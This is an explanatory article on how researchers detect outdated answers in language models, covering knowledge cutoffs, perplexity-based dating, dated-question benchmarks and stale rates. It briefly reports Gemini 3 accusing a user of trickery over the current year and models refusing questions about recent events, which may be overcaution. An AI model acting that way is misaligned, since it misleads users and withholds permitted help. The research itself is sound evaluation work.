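# Detecting stale and superseded beliefs in deployed language models

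## What makes a model's answer out of date

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on a very large body of text that ends at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and then keep it in use for months or years. In that time governments change, medical bodies rewrite their guidelines, and users come to want different things. Some answers that were right when training ended become wrong, but the model still gives them just as fluently.

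Detecting stale beliefs means finding out-of-date answers and what produces them. "Belief" here means a stable pattern of answers and actions, with no claim about inner experience. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues gave an early description of the problem in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), noting that many facts expire, such as the name of a president or the team a basketball player plays for. They built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about such facts, which researchers still use.

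### How one model comes to hold several versions of a fact

Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights contain no list of facts that an engineer could open and correct. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) starts from a standard account of how models recall facts. Given "The capital of France is", the model adds attributes of France to its internal representation of the word "France". It also moves information about the requested relation, capital city, to the last word of the prompt, where it extracts the matching attribute.

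Some facts have different answers for different years. For example, the correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Niwa and colleagues traced how a year at the front of the prompt affects the answer in four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of seven or eight billion parameters. They ran the same prompt with two different years and copied the internal state at the end of the subject's name from one run into the other. The answer for the copied year became more probable, the answer for the original year became less probable, and the answers for other years hardly changed. So the models hold several answers to the same prompt, and the year helps select one. The experiment covered only facts for which the models already got at least two different answers right, so it shows how successful selection works but not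 how often selection succeeds.

A model learns conflicting versions of a fact because its training text spans many years and training generally ignores the date of each document. It learns from both an article that puts LeBron James at the Cavaliers and a later one that puts him at the Lakers. Dhingra and colleagues call the result averaging, meaning that the model has low confidence in any of the correct answers. They trained the same model twice on news from 2010 to 2018, once with the year written in front of each text and once without. On TempLAMA queries from those years, the dated version scored only slightly higher, at 29.6 against 28.1 on a 100-point scale of word overlap. But when only the dated version was right, the undated one frequently named whoever had been more prominent over the whole training period.

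A model may also favour the older version of a fact because people have had more time to write about it. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) proposed this as a hypothesis in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* and tested it only indirectly. Their main point is that a model may give an outdated answer either because the newer fact is missing from its weights or because it is there but the model gives the older one.

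### A fact with dates attached

Calling an answer outdated requires a record of when each answer was right. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) writes a fact together with its period of validity: Barack Obama, president, USA, 20 January 2009, 20 January 2017. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, string such entries into a timeline. Take an entity *e*, say Japan, and a relation *r*, say prime minister. The fact φ = (*e*, *r*) is then a sequence of holders *h*₁, *h*₂, … whose terms do not overlap, and the correct answer at date *t* is

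a*(φ, t) = hᵢ, when startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ.

Because the inequality on the right is strict, the new holder counts from the day of the handover, so the answer for 20 January 2017 is Obama's successor. Dates that fall between two holders have no answer, and Elbadry and colleagues drop those queries.

Now let τ be the date at which a model's knowledge ends. The fact has *drifted* for that model if

a*(φ, τ) ≠ a*(φ, now).

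Drift therefore depends on the model as well as on the world. A change of government counts as drift for a model trained before it but not for one trained after it. The definition does not include the model's output, so an evaluator has to observe whether the model gives a stale answer. The formula compares only two dates, so it misses a change that later reversed. For a model whose training text ends in mid-2020, the American presidency has not drifted by December 2026, because Donald Trump holds the office on both dates, even though Joe Biden served a full term in between.

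### One office, several kinds of answer

Sanae Takaichi's government in Japan marked its first anniversary on 21 October 2026, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Government Marks One Year With Approval Ratings Above 60%*, and she was still in office in early December, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi says ¥10 mil aid to families of 3 or more children* (2026). Her predecessors were Shigeru Ishiba (from October 2024), Fumio Kishida (from October 2021), Yoshihide Suga (from September 2020) and Shinzo Abe (from December 2012). Suppose somebody questions a model in December 2026 and its training text ends in December 2023. That text ends during Kishida's term, before Ishiba and Takaichi took office.

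| Question | Answer | What kind of answer it is |
|---|---|---|
| Who is prime minister of Japan? | Sanae Takaichi | Current |
| Who is prime minister of Japan? | Fumio Kishida | Stale: he held the office at the cutoff and has left it since |
| Who is prime minister of Japan? | Shinzo Abe | Stale: he had already left office by the cutoff |
| Who was prime minister of Japan in 2019? | Yoshihide Suga | Wrong for an earlier year: Abe held the office, and nothing about 2019 has changed since training |
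| Who is prime minister of Japan? | Taro Kono | Confabulated: a real politician who has never held the office |

The rows follow the classification that Elbadry and colleagues needed to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They reserve the label "stale recall" for the Abe row and call the Kishida row "obsolete-current", though both are stale in the ordinary sense. The errors need different fixes. A model that learned its training text faithfully should answer "Kishida", and newer text or a web search would correct that answer. "Abe" is odder because the training text already covered two successors, and newer text would not help with the 2019 question. A model that answers "Kono" may never have learned the list of holders well enough to fall back on a past answer.

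Some wrong answers are out of date in one sense but not another. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama-2, a Meta model with a training cutoff of September 2022, named Toshiba instead of Sharp. Toshiba had once been the right answer, but the sale came before the cutoff, so the error does not come from a change after training. Elbadry and colleagues classify it with the errors about earlier years.

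A plain accuracy score gives one point for the first row of the table and nothing for the rest. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) prompted two small OLMo2 models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics, and graded each answer by hand. Before any training to follow instructions, the models gave the answer current at their 2023 cutoff for 4% of prompts. Another 81% of answers had been correct at an earlier date, and only 15% had never been correct. An accuracy score would count both groups as failures, along with the 54% of prompts that the versions with instruction training refused.

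The mix of outdated and invented answers differs a good deal between tests. In Elbadry and colleagues' data, on questions whose answers had changed since training, Llama-2 named a past holder of the position 355 times and somebody who had never held it 864 times. For Google's Gemma-2-9B the counts were 127 and 135. The questions covered football coaches and the chairs and owners of organisations as well as heads of government, and the obscurity of some of these positions may explain why invented names were so much more common than in other tests. Llama-2 also answered only 279 of roughly 2,000 questions correctly when the answer had not changed. A low score on changed facts is therefore weak evidence of staleness unless the evaluator compares it with the score on control items, which are questions of the same kind whose answers stayed the same.

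A benchmark's answer key can also be out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) documents cases in which models' answers matched current web results but not the key, so the benchmark scored up-to-date answers as errors.

### Comparing two answers by log-probability

Sorting answers into classes requires only their text, but evaluators often want to know more, such as how probable "Takaichi" was compared with the model's answer, "Kishida". At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. These products shrink quickly, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and a probability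 of 0.05 becomes about −3. A difference of 0.69 between two answers means that one is twice as probable as the other.

Each additional token can only lower an answer's total log-probability, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Van Adrichem and colleagues left the future tense out of one comparison of whole sentences because "will be" is one token longer than "was" or "is". Hossain and colleagues instead divide the total by the number of tokens to get a *length-normalised* log-probability.

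Ranking names by total log-probability can give a different result from ranking them by the mean per token. Suppose a two-token name has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and a three-token name has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The shorter name has the higher total (−1.61 against −1.71), but the longer one has the higher mean (−0.57 against −0.80). Averaging replaces the total's bias towards shorter names with a milder bias towards longer names whose last tokens are easy to guess from the first. Hossain and colleagues count the newer fact as present in a model when its mean log-probability, given a prompt that states the date, is at least −3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token.

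### Where superseded content sits

An outdated answer can come from a document the model is given as well as from its weights. Many deployed systems search for documents and add them to the model's prompt. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about cases where an outdated document overrides an answer that the model would have got right without it. *When Benchmarks Age* found a similar effect on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions with accompanying passages, where answers moved back towards older information when the researchers included the old passage.

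Assistants that work for one person over a long time also store notes about that person. A note about someone's commute may stay in storage after they move to another city. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios around such changes and found that models often accept an outdated assumption when the user's question contains it. Deleting the old note is not always right. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory may no longer support a decision but still be valid as a record of the past.

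The last source of out-of-date answers is the conversation itself. After a user withdraws a constraint they set some turns earlier, the model may go back to obeying it, which *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) calls "revocation inertia". An evaluator with access to the system can read its documents, notes and earlier turns, and remove them one at a time to see whether the answer changes. Evaluators can't inspect weights this way, which is why so much of the research concentrates on them.

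### What "superseded" means for facts, norms and instructions

For a fact, the timeline decides: a version is superseded once the next holder's term has begun. It remains true of its own period.

It is harder to determine when an answer about a norm is out of date. A professional rule, such as a dosing guideline or a building code, is superseded when the body with authority over it puts a new version into force or withdraws the old one. The change applies only from its effective date and within that body's jurisdiction, so the same answer can be stale in France and correct in Canada. Social attitudes have no issuing body and no single date on which they change. Surveys record shifts in the share of a population holding a view, but an evaluator can say at most that a model's answers match an earlier population better than the present one, which does not settle which population was right. For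 this reason, Elbadry and colleagues restrict their method to clean transitions and say that changes in norms and in scientific consensus need other protocols.

An instruction is out of date when it is no longer in force, since instructions are neither true nor false. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, defines an instruction as superseded if an instruction in a later message *at the same level* contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. The levels, from highest to lowest, are the Spec's own root rules, system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. If a developer has told the assistant to answer in French, a user's later request for English does not supersede that, because the user ranks below the developer. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the Spec leans towards treating the earlier context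 as still relevant. An evaluator can therefore mark a model wrong for following an earlier instruction only if that instruction was clearly withdrawn.

### When an update stops short

An engineer might teach the December 2023 model that Takaichi is Japan's prime minister. The model may then give her name correctly but still answer no when asked whether Japan has ever had a woman as prime minister, even though her appointment changed that answer to yes. Evaluators therefore need one test for whether the model is stale on the question itself and another for whether a correction has reached the beliefs that depend on it. A dated timeline is enough for the first test, but the second requires the evaluator to work out what follows from the change and what should stay the same.

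The current year is a good test case, and van Adrichem and colleagues measured what year models take it to be in two ways. They asked models directly, and they also gave them the opening "In 2030 there", with many different years in place of 2030, to see whether a past tense or a present or future tense was more probable next. The implied year is the one at which the more probable tense switches from past to present or future. Telling a model in its prompt that it was some other year moved the stated year to the target in 94.6% of trials, but the implied year in only 1.7%. Changing the weights to move the tenses shifted the implied year and left the stated year almost unchanged. A model that gives the year as 2040 and then continues "In 2030 there" with "will" has contradicted itself, even if verb tense is a habit of grammar and not a belief. Chao and colleagues report a similar weakness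 with stored notes, finding that models struggle to recognise when one change in a user's life should invalidate related memories.

How much the word "belief" can imply about a model depends on results like these. The behavioural sense has respectable support in philosophy, where one family of views treats a belief as a set of dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls the versions that make no appeal to conscious experience "narrow dispositionalism". *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows a working definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things consistent with it. The same paper acknowledges that question answering gives only a limited view of what a model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) examines internal representations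 and sets four conditions for one to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured models' beliefs from their behaviour. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases, such as whether a given patient has kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ordered the remaining responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. The cases were all uncertain yes/no questions and none concerned an outdated fact, so the result may not apply to outdated beliefs. By the same standard, the models that van Adrichem and colleagues told to assume another year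 had no single belief about the year, because no single number predicts both what they stated and the tenses they used.

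## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

An evaluator has to establish when a model's knowledge ends before sorting its errors. For example, a model might name Fumio Kishida as prime minister of Japan. Newer text should correct this error if the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, but may not help if its training text runs to mid-2026 and already covers both of his successors.

### What developers state

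The developer's documentation is the obvious place to start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the launch to 3 September. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current Claude models, including Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives the release months of the other three. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers an older model, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", though both fall in January 2026.

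| Model | Stated cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 |

Even copying a published cutoff date can go wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) puts the cutoff of Claude Opus 4.7 at "early 2025", but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts it at January 2026. The error was harmless there because the forecasting questions closed in September 2026 or later. In a test about events of mid-2025, it would have made the model's recall of its training data look like accurate forecasting. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, publish no cutoff date.

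The larger problem is that a stated cutoff gives only the date of the newest training text. It doesn't indicate how much of the text is that new or how much of it the model retained.

### Perplexity on dated text

The idea of measuring the date instead goes back to Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They defined a model's *effective cutoff* for a given resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *N* tokens,

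perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it) ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token. A mean of −3 gives a perplexity of about 20, meaning the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data has low perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of each month's values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. Since the topics are the same every month, a dip points to the version of Wikipedia that influenced the model most. News results have to be interpreted differently, because each month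 brings new articles instead of new versions of old ones. On New York Times articles, the signal was a rise in perplexity, which began in early 2020 for models whose web text ended that year.

The method worked well on models trained only on the Pile, a public dataset that contains a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. Their perplexity dropped noticeably on Wikipedia versions from around that month. RedPajamas, a newer model, had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

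Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training sets. The first is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Most large training sets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes successive snapshots of the web, and a 2023 snapshot holds many copies of years-old versions of Wikipedia articles. In the RedPajamas data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. The second is failed deduplication. Developers' filters for repeated documents miss copies that differ only in white space or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate while the newest copy appears once. The Pile's builders deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of the Pythia model trained without those repeats, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

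Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method as a way of dating a whole model. They compared its estimates with the known training cutoffs of 13 base models (models without instruction training) and found an average error of 2.71 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since Cheng and colleagues set out to reveal this gap between the best-matched Wikipedia version and the end of the data. But it does show that an evaluator shouldn't treat the Wikipedia minimum as the end of everything the model knows.

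A rise in perplexity can also mislead. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a Classical Chinese model built from text up to 1840 on year-by-year annals that later historians compiled. Relative to a modern reference model, events after 1840 were about 38% harder for it to predict than events up to 1820. But other models of older text showed rises of 9 to 20% whether or not their training text stopped at 1840, so old-fashioned training text produces some of the effect even without a cutoff at that date.

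### Asking about dated events

Measuring perplexity requires the probabilities a model assigns to a text the evaluator chooses, and most companies that host models don't provide them. For a hosted model, the evaluator can instead ask about events with known dates and look for the date after which its answers fail.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, built a test of where a model's knowledge ends from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from these items, and the researchers selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They looked for questions whose answers nobody could have known beforehand, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. This criterion rules out questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The researchers prompt the model being tested to answer concisely,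 or to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A second model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The result for xAI's Grok-4 is close to the textbook case. Its mean score was about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell in two steps, in November 2024 and January 2025, while refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. xAI states a cutoff of November 2024. The scores of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B broke in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list. Google states a cutoff of August 2024 for both the large and the small Gemma 3 model, but the last break came in May 2024 for the large one and January 2024 for the small one.

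A model's measured cutoff depends as much on the subject of the questions as on the model. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated American financial facts, such as the inflation rate for a given month. They discarded the 47% of numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, the same Llama model's knowledge lasted until September 2023. Both dates are correct, because a model's knowledge of headlines may extend two years beyond its knowledge of exchange rates. An evaluator who wants to test knowledge of tax rules, for example, therefore needs dated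 questions about tax rules.

The evaluator also has to keep recent news out of the prompt. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, includes a notice about events after the model's training cutoff. With that notice in the prompt, questions about those events would make the model's training knowledge seem to end later than it does.

### Locating the break

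A hypothetical model's training text ends on 30 June. An evaluator asks it the same number of questions about each month from January to October. The share of correct answers is 0.8 for each month through June and 0.1 for each month after that. To test a possible break between two months, the evaluator splits the monthly scores there, calculates the mean of each side, and adds up the squared differences between each score and the mean of its side. The best break has the smallest total.

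Now suppose coverage of the last months is thin because people had only begun to write about those events when the developer collected the text. The scores might then be 0.8 for January to March, 0.6 for April, 0.4 for May, 0.2 for June and 0.1 from July on.

| Break placed after | Total, full coverage | Total, thin coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| March | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| April | 0.65 | **0.10** |
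| May | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| June | **0.00** | 0.32 |
| July | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The calculation finds the true date with full coverage, but with thin coverage it gives April, which is two months early, and May fits almost as well. Real data also add sampling noise. At about 30 questions a month, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will often score anywhere from 41% to 59%.

Pęzik and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, which can place several breaks. It adds a fixed penalty for each break and selects the set of breaks with the lowest total of fitting error and penalties. In the thin-coverage example, a penalty of 0.05 produces two breaks, after March and after May, although the training text faded out gradually.

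Qian and colleagues used a simpler rule. They set the cutoff at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 accuracy. When they lowered the threshold from halfway to a third of the way up from chance, the estimates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one quarter. For GPT-4o, the gap between the end of its knowledge and the end of its claimed knowledge grew from one quarter to six. Because estimates can depend this much on the threshold, a published effective cutoff is hard to interpret without the rule used to calculate it.

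### Several breaks in one model

More than half of the 35 models that Pęzik and colleagues list have two or more breaks, which they call partial cutoffs. Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4, whose mean score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second break but doesn't reflect the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model may have had its main training on text up to early 2023 and a lighter update later.

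Their numbers have other possible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. If a refusal scores zero, its mean on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 in both periods, so the February 2023 break would consist almost entirely of extra refusals. The model may have refused more often because it had less knowledge, or because its later training made it cautious about recent events. Qian and colleagues show that refusals can greatly understate a model's knowledge. They made models choose a value even while disclaiming knowledge of it, and GPT-5 got 75% of the disclaimed facts within its knowledge window right.

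The date is also suspicious, because twelve of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their first break in February 2023. It would be odd for nine companies to have finished a stage of training in the same month. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or a web source that all nine developers used began to provide less text.

Comparing a model with human forecasters can rule out the possibility that its error rose because later questions were harder. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured forecasting error with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did about equally well on questions from before and after the models' cutoffs (0.232 against 0.243).

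*ViAdminShift* (2026) warns that a break can also appear where a model has the newer fact but gives the older one by default. For these reasons, *FutureBench* (2026) uses cutoff dates only to group its questions, then checks question by question what each model can answer.

### The date a model assumes

A model also needs an estimate of today's date, and that may lag as well. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release, with web search accidentally switched off. According to Diplo's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024. It denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, but accepted the date once it could search the web. Karpathy suspected that this early version had an outdated system prompt, so the error may not have come entirely from the weights.

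Van Adrichem and colleagues systematically measured what year models assume it is, using the year a model outputs and the year implied by its verb tenses. In instruction-trained models with no date in the prompt, both were within a year of the end of the training data. These models in effect treat their training cutoff as the present, which is wrong from the day of release. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, when its training cutoff will be about 17 months in the past.

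The implied year is a fair estimate of a model's training cutoff, with an average error of 0.85 years across the same 13 base models. Including the month reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but this version placed OLMo2-7B's cutoff five years too late. Like perplexity, the method needs access to token probabilities.

The year a model states is a poorer guide, because it comes largely from the examples that developers use to teach the model to follow instructions. Before that training, OLMo2-1B gave widely scattered years in response to ten differently worded prompts. Afterwards, it answered 2023 to all ten. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the stated year moved with them. This may be why models are often wrong about their cutoffs. Grok-4 put its cutoff in late 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years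 before its accuracy dropped.

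## Building a test for outdated facts

An evaluator can use a model's effective cutoff to identify changes the model may have missed. To find which of the model's answers are out of date, the evaluator also needs questions about facts that changed, with the old and new answers to each.

Researchers have built test sets for outdated facts for several years. *StaleBench* (2026) notes that the facts in TempLAMA (2021) come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, and cover 2010 to 2020. StreamingQA (2022) gave each question a date and drew the answers from dated news articles. FreshQA (2024) consists of 600 human-written questions whose answers its maintainers update.

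### Finding facts that changed

Wikidata is a popular source because many of its entries have start and end dates. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) used it in *EvolveBench* to list the successive heads of countries, officers of companies and other organisations, and clubs of athletes. The athletes' dates were often wrong, especially for football players on loan, so the researchers replaced those dates using career records from a sports site. They also updated entries by hand from Wikipedia, up to 31 December 2024.

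Failing to check that the answers are current can ruin a test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of questions built from Wikidata, in which about 75% of the questions about company headquarters had stale answers. For example, Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019.

A second method is to compare copies of a source from different dates. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao et al., 2024) compares versions of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and sorts facts about people into three classes. *Stable* facts are the same throughout. *Evolved* facts were there in 2021 and have changed since. *Uncharted* facts first appear after January 2024, the date used as the model's cutoff. To check an evolved or uncharted fact, *EvoWiki* requires that the person's current Wikipedia page mention the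 new value and that the earlier version not mention it.

A weakness of this method is that it dates facts by when they were entered, rather than when they happened. If a volunteer adds somebody's 2015 job to Wikidata in March 2024, the job looks like a new fact. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that new uploads can contain older knowledge. This may partly explain why the two small models they tested answered about 10% of the uncharted questions correctly from memory, although lucky guesses would have the same effect.

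Official update notices avoid this problem because the publisher dates each change. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called evolveQA, built from three sets of notices: product updates from Amazon's cloud business AWS, product updates from Microsoft's Azure, and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. A language model grouped notices on the same subject and looked for details that changed between them, such as how far back a customer can retrieve data from a call-centre service. It wrote a question about each detail, then extracted the answer from every dated notice. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 questions and found that 94% of the details really had changed and that over 91% of the answers were correct.

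Nakshatri and colleagues build a separate evolveQA answer key for each model. They discard any notice dated after the model's stated cutoff and keep only questions whose answer changed before it, so in principle every newer answer was available during training. This leaves 717 questions for a model with a cutoff of August 2023 and 922 for one with a cutoff of August 2024. EvoWiki's evolved class mixes changes from before January 2024 with changes from after it, so it can't separate facts that were missing from a model's training data from facts that were there but that the model didn't use.

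### Writing the questions

Some updates add to an older answer without making it wrong. For example, AWS may announce a new way for its search service Kendra to obtain information about users while the earlier ways keep working. A question about how Kendra does this then has several valid answers, and giving the oldest one isn't stale. A question about how many AWS regions offer Kendra has only one right answer at a time, so it suits a test of outdated facts much better. evolveQA contains both kinds of question.

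Scores also depend on the subject of the questions. When Zhu and colleagues asked about past periods, models scored about 80% on average for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for other organisations. A test that covers only presidents and prime ministers will therefore make a model look better informed than it is.

Yes/no questions are easy to score but reward a model that tends to answer yes. Google's small Gemma3-4B answered yes to about 81% of the evolveQA control questions whose correct answer was yes, and to about 63% of those whose correct answer was no. Nakshatri and colleagues therefore ask about each fact twice, once with the current value and once with a wrong one, and give credit only if the model gets both right.

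The control items should resemble the changed ones in everything except the change. Nakshatri and colleagues wrote their controls from other notices in the same three collections, on topics where fewer facts had changed. This keeps the general subject the same, but the two groups may still differ in difficulty. The Vietnamese reform benchmark *ViAdminShift* matches the two groups more closely, because its controls are places the reform did not change.

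### From replies to a stale rate

Once the current and earlier answers are recorded, an evaluator can classify each reply as current, outdated or never correct. EvoWiki does this by matching text, which takes little compute but is unreliable when a reply mentions both answers. For example, "Kishida left in 2024 and Takaichi holds the office now" contains an old name but is not a stale answer. evolveQA instead uses a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify each reply by comparing it with the current and all earlier answers. A human check found that about 96% of its classifications were correct.

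Here is an invented example of what the controls add. Two models each answer 100 questions about facts that changed after their training and 100 control questions.

| Reply | Model A, changed | Model A, control | Model B, changed | Model B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer | 45 | 70 | 45 | 50 |
| Earlier answer | 33 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Never correct | 22 | 22 | 45 | 45 |

Both models score 45% on the changed items, but the 55% they get wrong includes other errors as well as stale answers. Comparing the wrong answers with the stored old answers separates the two. Model A has a stale rate of 33% and an other-error rate of 22%, while Model B has a stale rate of 10% and an other-error rate of 45%.

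Model A names an earlier holder for eight of the control items, perhaps someone who left office long before its training ended, so it would probably have made about eight such errors on the changed items anyway. Subtracting those leaves 25 stale answers that the recent changes explain, which equals the drop in accuracy from 70 to 45. The same subtraction leaves five for Model B. Training on newer text could therefore raise A's score considerably but would do little for B, which mostly never learned the facts. With only 100 items in each group, the margin of error on these differences is about 13 or 14 points either way, so A's drop of 25 is real but B's drop of five could be chance.

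To make this comparison, the evaluator has to store earlier answers for the control items as well as for the changed ones.

### What three benchmarks found

EvoWiki has 3,819 stable, 3,491 evolved and 2,954 uncharted questions. Tang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, first from memory alone. These are the results for questions that need only one fact:

| Class | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
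|---|---|---|
| Stable | 31.6% correct | 29.8% correct |
| Evolved | 7.0% current, 17.7% outdated | 5.8% current, 14.1% outdated |
| Uncharted | 10.8% correct | 10.0% correct |

On evolved questions, Llama gave an outdated answer more than twice as often as the current one, but about three quarters of its replies matched neither. It also got over two thirds of the stable questions wrong, so it is closer to Model B than to Model A. When the prompt included a sentence with the current answer, Llama's score on evolved questions rose to 75.2%, but it still gave the outdated answer 8.2% of the time.

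EvolveBench measures more broadly how well a model handles dates. It tests whether a model can recall who held a position at a given time, ignore a passage from the wrong period, refuse questions about impossible dates, understand dates expressed through other events ("when George W. Bush was president"), and put events in order or calculate dates. Of the 15 models Zhu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest published average, 79.4. That average excludes the date calculations, on which GPT-4o scored 44.7. Including them lowers its average to 75.9.

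Passages from the wrong period lowered scores the most. When Zhu and colleagues asked about a past date but supplied a paragraph about the present holder, the scores of five models fell by 48% on average. An outdated paragraph supplied with a question about the present lowered them by 18%. EvolveBench has no control items, so if a model cannot name a company's chief executive for a given date, the test doesn't show whether the model confused the dates or never learned the names.

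evolveQA's results are easier to interpret because it includes static questions as controls. In their abstract, Nakshatri and colleagues report drops of "up to 31%" compared with static questions, meaning percentage points. The largest drop was Claude 3 Haiku's on disease outbreaks, where it answered 60.7% of the static questions correctly and 29.4% of those about changed facts, or about half as many. Nearly all of the twelve models did worse on changed facts in all three subjects. One exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which scored slightly higher on changed facts about Azure (17.6%) than on static ones (16.9%), perhaps because it knew too little about Azure for much to go stale. The models gave outdated answers to between 23% and 54% of the open questions. All twelve date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

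### Multiple-choice against free answers

The twelve models scored between 12% and 51% on changed facts when they had to write the answer themselves, and between 53% and 76% when they could choose from a list. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models have the newer fact in their weights but often fail to recall it without help.

Their control items support only part of this conclusion, because a list of options makes static questions easier too.

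| Model and subject | Changed: free → multiple-choice | Gain | Static: free → multiple-choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, AWS | 27.0 → 63.3 | 36.4 | 46.4 → 82.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, AWS | 29.6 → 60.0 | 30.3 | 55.4 → 82.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, outbreaks | 50.6 → 72.9 | 22.2 | 71.4 → 86.3 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, outbreaks | 29.4 → 66.7 | 37.3 | 60.7 → 81.5 | 20.8 |

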